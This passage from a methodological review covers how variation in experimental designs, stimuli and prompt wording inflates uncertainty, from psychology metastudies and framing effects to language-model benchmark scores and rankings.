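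These comparisons are harder to interpret because H depends on sample size. If each competition experiment had used 4,000 people instead of 400, its ordinary standard error would have been smaller and H would have been about 5, even though the true effects differed by the same amount. τ does not depend on sample size in this way. Among the estimates in units of Cohen's d, the median τ was 0.06 across populations and 0.23 across designs, so effects still varied nearly four times as much across designs. When many laboratories repeat an experiment with the same materials, they are usually testing the smaller source of variation.

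However, the figure for populations may be too low. Krefeld-Schwalb and Hua object in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations* that any such estimate depends on which populations the researchers sampled. In *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al* (2025), Holzmeister and colleagues largely accept this, since most of the samples came from Western countries, but they dispute the evidence that populations vary much more.

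Holzmeister and colleagues also calculated how heterogeneity changes the probability that the hypothesis behind a significant result is true. Suppose that 30% of the general hypotheses researchers test are true, and that each study has 90% power and uses the 5% significance level. Without heterogeneity, 88.5% of significant results would come from tests of true hypotheses. With an H of 2, close to the value for the competition study, a study's false-positive rate as a test of the general hypothesis would rise from 5% to about 33%, and its power would fall to about 74%. Only 49.2% of significant results would then come from tests of true hypotheses.

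One crude remedy is to double the standard error of any study that uses a single design. Holzmeister and colleagues think their estimates imply roughly this, but consider it too early to recommend a particular multiplier. They prefer fewer and much larger studies in which researchers vary the design systematically and commit to an analysis in advance.

### One game in 360 versions

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran a study of this kind without asking other teams for designs. In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a shared fund, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping the money. In some versions, players can pay to reduce others' earnings, usually to punish those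 who contribute little. Economists have disagreed for two decades about whether this leaves groups better off.

Alsobay and colleagues described the game by 14 features, such as the number of players, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. They sampled 360 versions, in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish each other, and recruited 7,100 people. In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But punishing someone costs both players money, and the groups' earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everyone contributes fully.

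The second wave tested 20 new pairs, with 8 to 12 repetitions of each. Punishment reduced earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst case and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. The real range is probably narrower, since these are the lowest and highest of 20 noisy estimates. Heterogeneity accounted for 37% of the variation among the estimates, and sampling error accounted for the rest. In the competition study, heterogeneity accounted for 72.8%.

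Alsobay and colleagues had chosen the features themselves, so they could go further than Huber and colleagues in explaining the differences. They trained statistical models on the first wave and used them to predict the effect of punishment in the second. The models predicted it better than laypeople and experts did. Whether players could communicate was the most useful predictor, and it also changed how other features mattered. For example, how much a longer game improved the effect of punishment depended on whether the players could chat.

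All 360 versions were still public goods games, played online through the same interface. If Alsobay and colleagues had invited outside teams to test whether punishment helps groups, some would probably have used a different task that the 14 features could not have described.

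## Risky choices and randomized procedures

A single laboratory can vary the details of an ordinary psychology experiment, much as Alsobay and colleagues varied the public goods game. The *risky-choice framing effect* is a good test case. People choose differently depending on whether a problem describes the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Psychologists have repeated the classic demonstration on a huge scale and varied many of its details.

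Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published that demonstration in 1981. An unusual disease threatens to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programs. In the gain frame, the certain option is that "200 people will be saved", while the risky option gives a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the loss frame, the certain option is that "400 people will die", while the risky option gives a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. The programs are the same in both frames, but 72% of participants chose the certain option in the gain frame and 78% chose the risky one in the loss frame.

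*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* reports an effect of about d = 0.60 for this problem. The Many Labs project, in which many laboratories repeated published experiments, found the same value. A survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of 0.61 on a similar scale for percentages, roughly equivalent to the gap between 35% and 65%. The 1981 percentages give 1.05 on that scale. The original result was therefore unusually large, but the story clearly produces the effect.

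All of these figures describe one stimulus, but textbooks make a claim about risky choices in general, including investments and medical treatments. This evidence therefore has the same limit as the replications with one crime video. In a commentary in *Social Psychology*, Monin and Oppenheimer (2014) valued Many Labs as a test of whether findings hold across laboratories, but noted that it shared psychology's reliance on single vignettes. They urged researchers to routinely write several versions of their materials and treat them as random factors, partly to get more realistic effect sizes.

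### One example for each category

*Stimulus sampling* means using several examples of a category instead of one. Psychologists had mostly recommended it for testing whether a result extends to other examples. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, pointed out a more basic problem with using only one. If a man and a woman give the same speech and the man persuades more listeners, the data can't separate the effect of his sex from that of his voice or face, just as with the two stories in the honesty study. Wells and Windschitl argued that the sample size in such a study is effectively one, no matter how many people listen.

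Research on child witnesses provides an example. Some studies found that jurors believed children less than adults, others found no difference, and others found that jurors believed children more. Most used one child and one adult, who read the same testimony from a script. In 1989, Wells and two colleagues used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, with seven mock jurors rating each. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen child had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, which would explain why the earlier studies disagreed.

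Wells and Windschitl also tested whether psychologists notice the problem. They emailed academics and students a description of an invented study in which one man and one woman asked passers-by for directions. The man got directions from 88% of the people he approached, and the woman from 57%. Some recipients read a version that called the pair "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", while others read one that called them Frank and Judy. Among faculty members, fewer than 15% of those who read the first version mentioned the lack of other men and women as a flaw, compared with 63% of those who read the second. Published articles nearly always use the first wording.

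Wells and Windschitl did not say how many examples would be enough, and said that no clear rule or formula exists, but they thought two or three hardly sufficient. If children and adults are equally credible on average, and a researcher picks two of each, there is a one-in-three chance that both children will be more credible than both adults or the reverse. The chance of such a clean split is one in ten with three of each and one in 35 with four. These figures understate the risk of wrongly concluding that children and adults differ, because the group averages will usually differ even without a clean split, and with enough jurors that difference will be statistically significant.

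A small sample of stimuli can also reverse a real difference, which Wells and Windschitl called *diametrical error*. If adults are more credible than children on average but the two groups overlap by half, a randomly chosen child will be more credible than a randomly chosen adult about 11% of the time. With 71% overlap, this rises to about 23%. Recruiting more jurors makes the reversed result more likely to reach significance.

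The disease problem avoids the simplest form of the fault. The same disease threatens the same 600 people in both frames, so the story can't account for the difference in choices. But later experiments on the wording showed that the two versions differ in more than the frame.

### How a metastudy works

Writing a few more vignettes still leaves most of an experiment fixed, including its timing, layout and instructions. Baribault, Donkin and colleagues (2018), in *Metastudies for robust tests of theory*, proposed randomizing as many of these features as possible. They traced the idea partly to Clark, who had suggested randomization in 1973 as a remedy for the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A *metastudy* is one large study built in this way:

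1. The researchers separate the features that define the effect from those that the theory treats as irrelevant. In the disease problem, the frame defines the effect, while the number of lives is incidental.
2. They choose a range of values for each incidental feature. Together, these ranges define what Baribault and colleagues call the *method space*.
3. They draw a new value for every incidental feature and run a very small experiment with those settings, including all the conditions needed to measure the effect. They do this hundreds or thousands of times.
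4. They fit a hierarchical model, which is a mixed model that gives each small experiment its own effect.

The model in the last step describes the effect in small experiment m as

effect in m = β + σγₘ

where β is the average effect, σ is the standard deviation of the effects, and γₘ is how many standard deviations experiment m lies from the average. The ratio ρ = σ/β measures how sensitive the effect is to the features that varied. Baribault and colleagues suggest that a ρ below about a third or a quarter indicates a robust effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, a ρ of a third means that only about one setting in 700 would reverse the effect, while a ρ of 2 means that nearly a third would.

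Each of these experiments provides little evidence on its own. But spreading a given number of responses over more settings makes the average more precise, for the same reason that the honesty study needed more stories rather than more people.

### Cues that people cannot see

Baribault and colleagues tried the method on a 2015 experiment about subliminal cues. Participants moved a mouse pointer to the centre of a target and clicked. Just before the target appeared, they saw a letter that signalled whether to favour speed or accuracy. On some trials, strings of symbols came immediately before and after the letter, a technique called *masking* that can prevent people from consciously seeing the letter. The original researchers had reported that masked letters still influenced behaviour.

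Six laboratories in three countries tested 346 people, who each completed 14 blocks of trials. The computer drew new settings for 14 features at the start of each block, giving up to 4,844 small experiments. The effect was how much closer to the centre people clicked after an accuracy cue than after a speed cue. With masked cues, it averaged 3.36 millimetres, but its standard deviation across settings was 6.46 millimetres, so ρ was about 2.

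Baribault and colleagues then estimated ρ for one feature at a time. Some of the results were:

| Feature | Values used | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blank interval | 250 to 750 milliseconds | 0.93 |
| Duration of the masked cue | 0 to 50 milliseconds | 0.90 |
| Duration of the first mask | 0 to 50 milliseconds | 0.42 |
| Laboratory | Six locations | 0.36 |
| Contrast of masks and cue | Half to full | 0.21 |
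| Colour of the target's centre | 13 colours | 0.10 |
| First symbol in the masks | Six symbols | 0.06 |

Timing mattered most, and colours and symbols hardly mattered. To find out why, Baribault and colleagues gave participants a second task after each block, which was to identify the masked cue, a letter, under the same settings. The cue had an effect only in settings where participants identified it at least 68% of the time. Where they could not see it, the data favoured no effect.

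The average of 3.36 millimetres combined many settings where nothing happened with some where people saw the letter and followed it. About three-quarters of the small experiments fitted no effect better than a positive one, and few showed a reversal, so the effects lacked the symmetrical spread that a bell curve with a ρ of 2 would produce. A researcher who reported only the average would have wrongly concluded that masked cues generally influence behaviour.

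One weakness of this explanation is that the computer did not assign visibility at random, so attentive participants may have been better at both identifying the letter and following it. But the computer did randomize the duration of the cue, and the large ρ for duration fits the explanation based on visibility.

The average effect also depends on the ranges from which the settings are drawn. If the cues had lasted up to 100 milliseconds instead of 50, more people would have seen them and the average effect would probably have been larger. Unlike the population of crime videos, a metastudy's population of settings is one that everyone can inspect, but the researchers still chose it. Baribault and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions cover only the settings they sampled, and that a team can rarely list every feature that might matter. All their small experiments, for example, used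 a letter, a target and a mouse.

### Framing under varied conditions

In *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*, DeKay, Rubinchik and colleagues (2022) applied the method to risky-choice framing in three metastudies with 2,338 participants in total. As they had expected, the framing effect held up well across most of the features they varied. This is much better evidence for the textbook claim than another survey with the original story would be.

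The effect was up to twice as large when a slightly risky option replaced the certain one. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's own account of risky choice, predicts a smaller effect in this case. Fuzzy-trace theory, in which people reduce the options to simple ideas such as "some live" and "none live", predicts no change.

The framing effect also varied with the probabilities in the risky option. DeKay and Garge (2023), in *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect*, report that the effect in the metastudy was smaller at extreme probabilities, such as 1% or 99%, than at moderate ones. The disease problem uses probabilities of one-third and two-thirds, so its effect size may be a poor guide to decisions about rare dangers, such as the side effects of a vaccine.

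### Which half of the outcome people read

The wording of the options matters more than either of these features. In the original gain frame, participants read that the certain option will save 200 people, but not what will happen to the other 400. In the loss frame, they read that 400 people will die, but not what will happen to the other 200. The two versions therefore differ in which part of the outcome they describe, as well as in whether they refer to saving or dying.

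To separate these differences, DeKay and Dou wrote 18 versions of the problem (*Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, 2024). In each frame, each option mentioned only the good part of its outcome, only the bad part, or both. DeKay repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults (*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, 2026). Each person answered four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows how often people chose the risky option in some of the versions. Its example wording uses the numbers from the original disease problem.

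| Gain frame | Loss frame | Risky choices, gain | Risky choices, loss | Framing effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 saved, or a gamble described in full | 400 die, or a gamble described in full | 24% | 48% | 24 points |
| Both options described in full | Both options described in full | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| 400 not saved, or a gamble described in full | 200 do not die, or a gamble described in full | 35% | 26% | −10 points |
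| 200 saved, or a 2/3 chance that none are saved | 400 die, or a 1/3 chance that none die | 11% | 82% | 71 points |
| 400 not saved, or a 1/3 chance that 600 are saved | 200 do not die, or a 2/3 chance that 600 die | 62% | 21% | −41 points |

The first row is the standard framing effect. In the last three rows, the gambles and their outcomes are the same as before, but the effect ranges from a reversal of 41 points to an increase of 71. People mostly preferred whichever option was described more favourably.

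The second row is the cleanest test of the frame, because participants read the whole outcome of both options. Most earlier studies had found no effect in this case, but DeKay notes that they typically had fewer than 100 participants. With 477 participants, he found an effect of 10 points, less than half the size of the standard one. One possible reason is that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved". DeKay compared eight versions of the competing theories, and the only one that could explain the remaining effect allowed for this difference. He added that version after planning the study, so it needs a test on new data.

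The survey in 49 countries could not have revealed this, since every participant read the standard problem, with its mismatched frames. Randomizing the number of lives or the type of disaster wouldn't have revealed it either. Researchers found the mismatch by reading the problem closely and asking what else differed between the frames.

### Choosing stimuli by a rule

That kind of close reading is central to the approach in Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis (2025), *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*. They object that psychologists usually choose stimuli unsystematically and don't record how, which makes hidden differences between conditions likely. Averaging over the stimuli then makes those differences hard to detect.

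Their remedy for the first problem is called *Mix-and-Match*. The researcher divides the possible stimuli into groups, draws from each group by a stated, repeatable rule, and pairs stimuli across conditions so that they differ as little as possible except in the hypothesized cause. To study framing, a researcher might list several kinds of decision, such as medical and financial, draw some from each kind, and write gain and loss versions that mention exactly the same parts of the outcome.

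For the second problem, they propose *stimulus plots*. One panel shows the average response to each stimulus in each condition, and another shows the effect for each stimulus, sorted from smallest to largest. A line marks how much the effects would differ by chance if every stimulus had the same true effect. The line slopes upward because the effects are sorted, and sampling error would make even 20 identical effects look unequal.

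Simonsohn gives an example from a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing if it was intentional. Across 20 pairs of vignettes, the average acceptability rating was 2.55 for unintentional acts and 3.20 for intentional ones. The effect was significant for only 11 pairs. The largest effect came from a vignette about a man who cut himself, either deliberately to cope with emotional pain or by accident while chopping vegetables. Participants may have wanted to get him help rather than expose him. The smallest came from a vignette about a woman who surprised her husband with opera tickets, which is hardly wrongdoing.

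In another study, 105 students chose partners for a task from photographs. They chose Black partners 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other, and the published article concluded that an expansive, confident pose made no difference. But about half of the individual partners showed a significant effect, in one direction or the other. One man's share fell from 47% to 13% when he posed expansively. The average gap between poses, ignoring direction, was 12.7 percentage points. If about half the students saw each pose, chance alone would produce a gap of only six or seven points. So the pose, or something else that differed between each partner's two photographs, did affect choices, but the effects cancelled out in the average.

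Simonsohn calls the explanations for the first study speculative, and testing them would require new experiments. The plots can also tempt a researcher to decide, after seeing the results, that the weakest vignettes were flawed and drop them, which can make almost any effect look consistent. The plots are safest when the researcher fixes the rule for selecting stimuli in advance and reports every stimulus.

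### What many stimuli are for

Advice on how many stimuli to use differs between the two approaches. Simonsohn thinks that five to ten can be more than enough in many situations. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* refers to simulations in which detecting smaller effects may take more than 100.

Much of this gap depends on how much the effect varies across stimuli. If every stimulus appears in both conditions and participants are unlimited, an 80% chance of detecting the average effect takes about 10 stimuli when ρ is 1, about 34 when ρ is 2, and nearly 100 when ρ is 3.5. Five to ten stimuli are enough to estimate an average only when the effect is fairly consistent.

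But Simonsohn and his co-authors use several stimuli less to estimate an average than to show whether an effect occurs for the reason the researcher proposed. If the effect disappears in half the vignettes, the cause may be a confound or a condition the theory left out. A researcher running a metastudy samples settings from a range to learn whether the effect persists across it, and so should include as many incidental features as possible, without needing a reason to suspect each one.

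With 1,000 participants and ten vignettes, a researcher can estimate the effect of each vignette fairly well. With the same number of participants and hundreds of settings, the researcher can estimate the average effect more precisely, but each setting has too little data to interpret individually, so the researcher has to compare groups of settings that share a feature.

Research on framing supports both careful selection and randomization. Randomizing incidental features would have exposed the mismatched descriptions only if someone had already thought to include them among the features to vary, which favours careful selection. But careful selection guided by the existing theories would probably have missed the larger effect with slightly risky options. In practice, the two approaches differ less than they seem to, since Baribault and colleagues also reached their main conclusion by examining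 why the effect varied, not from the average.

### Mapping a space of experiments

*Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) proposes that researchers organize whole fields in a similar way to a metastudy, which tests one effect. The title refers to Allen Newell's 1973 complaint that psychologists tested one yes-or-no question after another and never managed to combine the answers.

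Almaatouq and colleagues argue that little has changed. For a century, researchers have tested whether groups outperform the same number of people working alone. In some experiments groups do better, because members share information and correct mistakes, while in others they do worse, because members make less effort or quarrel. The experiments differ in their tasks, incentives, time limits and participants, and nobody designed them to be comparable. A later meta-analysis can't make them comparable, because it has no common description of how the experiments differ.

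In their proposal, *integrative experiment design*, researchers first list the features of the situation and the participants that might matter, including those from rival theories, and treat each feature as a dimension of a *design space*. Every possible experiment is a point in this space. The researchers sample points, run those experiments, build theories that predict the results, and test the theories at new points. The study of 360 public goods games is an example.

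Even with only two values each, fourteen features produce 16,384 combinations. Researchers can test only a small fraction of these and must rely on a model to predict the results for the rest.

The main objection is that researchers have to know which features matter before they can draw the map. Some commentators argued that researchers in many fields are still working out which tasks and theories capture what they want to study. A large programme built around one set of dimensions could discourage them from looking for better ones. Others pointed out that experimental sciences often progress by refining a procedure until disturbing influences disappear, rather than by sampling them.

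In *Replies to commentaries on beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (2024), Almaatouq and colleagues wrote that the commentaries had, on the whole, increased their confidence in the approach, while raising important considerations about how to use it. But researchers can add a dimension only after someone has thought of it. A team mapping risky choice in the 1980s could easily have listed the number of lives, the probabilities and the type of disaster as dimensions, then run thousands of experiments in which every gain frame mentioned the survivors and every loss frame mentioned the dead. This objection is weaker for public goods games, where economists already agree on the basic task.

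## Prompt wording in language-model benchmarks

DeKay's results for the disease problem show how much a few words can change people's choices, and the wording of a prompt can change a language model's answers too. A *benchmark* is a set of test questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. To run one, a researcher writes a template, with an instruction and a layout for the answer options, and inserts each question into it. The benchmark may contain thousands of questions, but they all use the same template, just as the 31 laboratories all used the same crime video. Adding more questions can't show whether another template would have given a different score.

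### Early results on formatting

In 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capitalization, spacing and separators. Messing cites their most striking result, a spread of 76 percentage points in accuracy between formats. That year, Moran Mizrahi and colleagues compared prompt variants on a large scale, found significant differences in accuracy, and called for testing models with many prompts. Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues proposed an efficient way to do this by estimating how a model's accuracy is distributed across prompts.

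Changing a prompt can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. This matters because people mostly use benchmarks to compare models, so a shift that affected every model equally would do little harm. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, describe a case in which labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Researchers cannot solve this by agreeing to use the best format, because Anton Voronov and colleagues found none that was consistently best across models.

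### Rigid answer scoring

Hua and colleagues suspected that much of this instability came from the scoring. Many researchers ignore what the model writes and treat the option it assigns the highest probability as its answer, a method called *log-likelihood scoring*. Others use a program to search the response for a fixed pattern or count the words it shares with the correct answer. One such word count gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the correct answer is "50 years". A template that leads a model to phrase its answers differently can therefore lower its score even if the answers are just as good.

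To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each, and had a judge model compare the responses with the correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation across templates of 28 percentage points with log-likelihood scoring, but 0.5 points with the judge. The ranking of the models also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open models, where 1 means that the ranking was the same under every template.

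| Benchmark | Log-likelihood scoring | Judge model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Rigid scoring explains much of the instability, but not all of it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking of these four models still changed considerably from one template to another. Hua and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 for that benchmark, but they include three commercial models, which are probably easy to tell apart from the open ones.

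Flexible scoring can work without a judge model. On the MATH benchmark, where a program recognizes equivalent expressions, the program and the judge both gave a rank correlation of 0.96. The judge also reduced the standard deviation for Llama 2, an older model, from 14 points to 2, so recent training doesn't seem to be the explanation.

### Formats that change the answer

Better scoring can't help if the format changes which answer the model chooses. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions about images. They created 48 formats by combining four kinds of label (such as A/B/C/D or 1/2/3/4), four ways of punctuating the label and three ways of separating the options. They also controlled for the order of the options. On one dataset, LLaVA-OV ranked second-lowest with one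 of the two most damaging formats and first with the other, and its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points.

Rosenthal and colleagues found that failures to follow instructions did not explain these changes. They traced part of the problem to the *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into the units a model processes. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the unit "A", which the model must produce as its answer, never appears in the prompt. Gemma 3's tokenizer always kept the letter separate, and Gemma 3 had the most stable accuracy of the seven models.

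These models could produce only enough text for a label, with no room for reasoning or explanation, so a judge model would have had nothing else to evaluate. This limit may explain why the results differ so much from those of Hua and colleagues, since a model can have the information needed to answer correctly and still produce the wrong label when it has to respond immediately.

Rosenthal and colleagues found smaller effects in two commercial models on one dataset. Across the 48 formats, accuracy ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% for GPT-5.2-mini and from 57.2% to 61.4% for GPT-5.2-nano. The mini version scored higher with every format. A range of about four points is far smaller than the 76 points in the early work, but it could easily change the order of two closely matched models.

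### Random prompts and fixed models

Messing applies generalizability theory to these choices, treating questions and prompt variants as random factors and deliberately chosen models as fixed. *Temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, is also a fixed factor. Messing compares it to a dose, which a researcher sets rather than samples.

Prompt variants can serve as a random sample only if they all measure the same thing. Messing therefore requires them to share a task or scoring rubric, inserted questions, an answer format, a level of reasoning and a scoring method. The wording of the instructions can vary, but a template that asks for step-by-step reasoning, for example, belongs in a separate condition.

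Including a prompt that omits a necessary instruction can change the conclusion about how much wording matters. Messing tested prompt variants on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Four variants gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran past the length limit. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth variant because its low score reflected the missing instruction rather than the models' knowledge.

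Once a researcher has estimated the variance components, the uncertainty in an average score for other designs follows from a formula like the one for the honesty study. Suppose the researcher uses N questions or other items, V prompt variants, M judge models and R repeated runs. Leaving out temperature and some smaller terms, Messing's formula is:

Var(score) = item/N + prompt/V + judge/M + item×prompt/(NV) + item×judge/(NM) + prompt×judge/(VM) + noise/(NVMR)

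Each word stands for a variance component. For example, item×judge is large if judges disagree about particular responses, and prompt×judge is large if rewording the prompt makes some judges stricter and others more lenient. Repeated runs reduce only the last term, which is usually the smallest.

Messing treats judges as fixed but still includes a term for them, to show how far the score might move with other judges. The resulting interval is too wide for a researcher who cares only about the judges actually used. It contained the true value in 99% to 100% of simulations instead of 95%.

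### Where the variance lies

The 141-item safety benchmark mentioned earlier, for which Messing projected the gains from extra prompts and judges, is AILuminate. Three judge models decided whether responses from four other models crossed safety lines. These were the largest sources of variance in the average score, along with prompt wording:

| Source | Share of variance |
| --- | --- |
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
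| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item by judge | 16.7% |
| Prompt by judge | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording alone | Under 0.5% |

Most responses were plainly safe, so the disagreement came from a few borderline cases, such as refusals that some judges considered inadequate. The three terms involving judges add up to 73%, and they still made up 68% to 83% when Messing removed each judge in turn, so a single eccentric judge can't be the explanation. Still, three judges give only a rough estimate of how much judges in general differ.

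In this application and another on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. A corrected confidence interval would therefore be roughly two to three times as wide as the ordinary one.

MMLU has an answer key, so it needs no judge. Messing tested three models on 200 MMLU questions. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and differences in which questions were hard for each model accounted for another 10.5%. All the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7%, but that figure is for a score averaged over four wordings. Most researchers use only one wording. For their scores, the prompt terms would be four times as large and would make up about 10% of the variance.

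### Small averages and changed rankings

Prompt wording can change which model ranks first even if it has no effect on average. Suppose model A scores 84% with one wording and 80% with another, while model B scores 80% and 84%. Each wording puts a different model first, but both give an average of 82%, so the variance component for wording alone is zero and all the variation is in the prompt-by-model interaction. The prompt-by-judge interaction on AILuminate, at 12.4%, is an effect of this kind. A new wording barely changed the average safety rating because some judges became stricter and others more lenient, but anyone relying on a single judge would have seen a change.

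For AI agents, Messing counts the *harness*, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, as a kind of prompt variant. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on practical computer tasks, and its published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. How well a harness suits a model varies with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. After Messing included this variation, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

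Developers can also exploit the variation. Messing cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, and published only the best result. Messing projects that if a judge model with one prompt replaced the voters, picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add about 41 rating points. Averaging over three judge models and five prompts would reduce this to 7 points.

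### Typos, quotation marks and paraphrases

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report the largest estimates for newer models. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, and tested two commercial and six open models. The table shows how many percentage points five of the models lost, on average over the benchmarks, from the most damaging change of each type.

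| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Padding at start and end | Added text, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Except for GPT-5, the models were robust to paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that this result may overstate their robustness, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions more uniform and easier to read. Typos lowered every model's score by several points, but the test was severe, since each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo.

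When Romanou and colleagues padded the text with five quotation marks at each end, Qwen3 8B fell behind the smaller Qwen3 4B. The larger model's average dropped from 78.5% with ordinary prompts to 62.0%, and the smaller model's dropped from 75.7% to 68.5%. Overall, a single type of change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases.

### Why the estimates differ

Romanou and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variance in most open models' results, and more than a quarter in the commercial models', to these changes. On MMLU, they attribute over half of the variance to them, whereas Messing attributes 2.7% to prompts.

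Part of the gap comes from what each study allowed to vary. Romanou and colleagues count two versions as equivalent if the correct answer stays the same and the text still contains the information needed to find it. A judge model checked 2,400 of their riskiest alterations and found only five failures. Messing requires the question to stay the same, which excludes typos. Either rule can be appropriate, depending on the purpose of the test. Typos belong in a test of how well a chatbot will serve people who type carelessly, but probably not in a test of how much medicine a model has learned.

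The percentages differ mainly because Romanou and colleagues divide up the variance of single answers, each either right or wrong, while Messing divides up the variance of an average score. If a model gets 80% of questions right, the variance of a single answer is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If 0.12 of this comes from differences in question difficulty, and 0.04 from the model getting the same question right with one wording and wrong with another, wording explains a quarter of the variance, about the same share as in the commercial models. But if a change of wording is as likely to help as to hurt, the effects mostly cancel out over 1,000 questions, and the score varies across wordings with a standard deviation of only about 0.6 percentage points.

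Hua and colleagues found evidence that the effects of prompt templates on individual questions largely cancel out in the average score. Three students marked a sample of answers by hand. The model was right with some templates and wrong with others on 27% of the questions in the sample, and on 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, but the average scores varied little between templates.

If some wordings are also better than others on all questions, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, this adds a variance of 0.0004, about 0.25% of the variance of a single answer. But averaging over more questions doesn't reduce this added variance. For a score based on 1,000 questions and one wording, the variance is 0.12/1,000 from questions, 0.04/1,000 from changed answers and 0.0004 from the wording as a whole. The last term is about 71% of the total. A percentage for prompt sensitivity therefore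 means little unless the researcher states whether it applies to single answers or to average scores, and how many questions and prompts went into the average.

Romanou and colleagues also ran each question only once with each change, so they could not separate the effect of wording from a model's tendency to give different answers to the same prompt. They therefore describe their estimate as an upper limit. But the drops in the table were mostly in one direction, which random noise can't explain.

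### What a score is meant to cover

NIST's *New Report* (2026) summarizes the US standards institute's publication AI 800-3, which distinguishes two measures. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The first treats the questions as fixed and the second treats them as random. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST recommends that evaluators state which one they are estimating and disclose the assumptions behind their analysis.

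NIST also demonstrates mixed models suited to right-or-wrong answers, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models often give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions. They can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of language models averaged about 83% on both a task about tables of data and a task about logical fallacies, but their answers to individual questions were more consistent on the tables task.

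Even when prompt wording doesn't vary, close rankings are often uncertain. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six open models on 1,497 questions, treating the models as fixed and the questions as random. The models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly when tested separately, but only three did after correction for multiple comparisons.

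NIST defines the wider population in terms of questions, but the same distinction applies to prompts. A company that will always use one template can treat it as fixed, because it needs to know how a model performs with that template. A researcher who claims that one model knows more than another needs to test more than one template, because the claim covers other templates too.

### More questions or more wordings

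Suppose a researcher can make 1,000 calls to the model in the 80% example. The table shows the standard error of the score, in percentage points, for several ways of using them. In the first column of results, the standard deviation of overall difficulty across wordings is two points. In the second, it is half a point, as Hua and colleagues found for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge.

| Design | Wordings differ by 2 points | Wordings differ by 0.5 points |
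| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 questions, one wording | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 500 questions, each in two wordings | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 250 questions, each in four wordings | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 questions, each in ten wordings | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 questions, ten wordings, one per question | 1.4 | 1.3 |

If every question has to appear in every wording, adding a second wording means asking fewer questions, which is worthwhile only when wordings differ a lot. The researcher can avoid this tradeoff by dividing the questions at random among ten wordings. This design requires no more calls than a single wording and has the smallest standard error in both columns. A researcher who wants to know which questions are sensitive to wording would still need to ask some of them in more than one wording.

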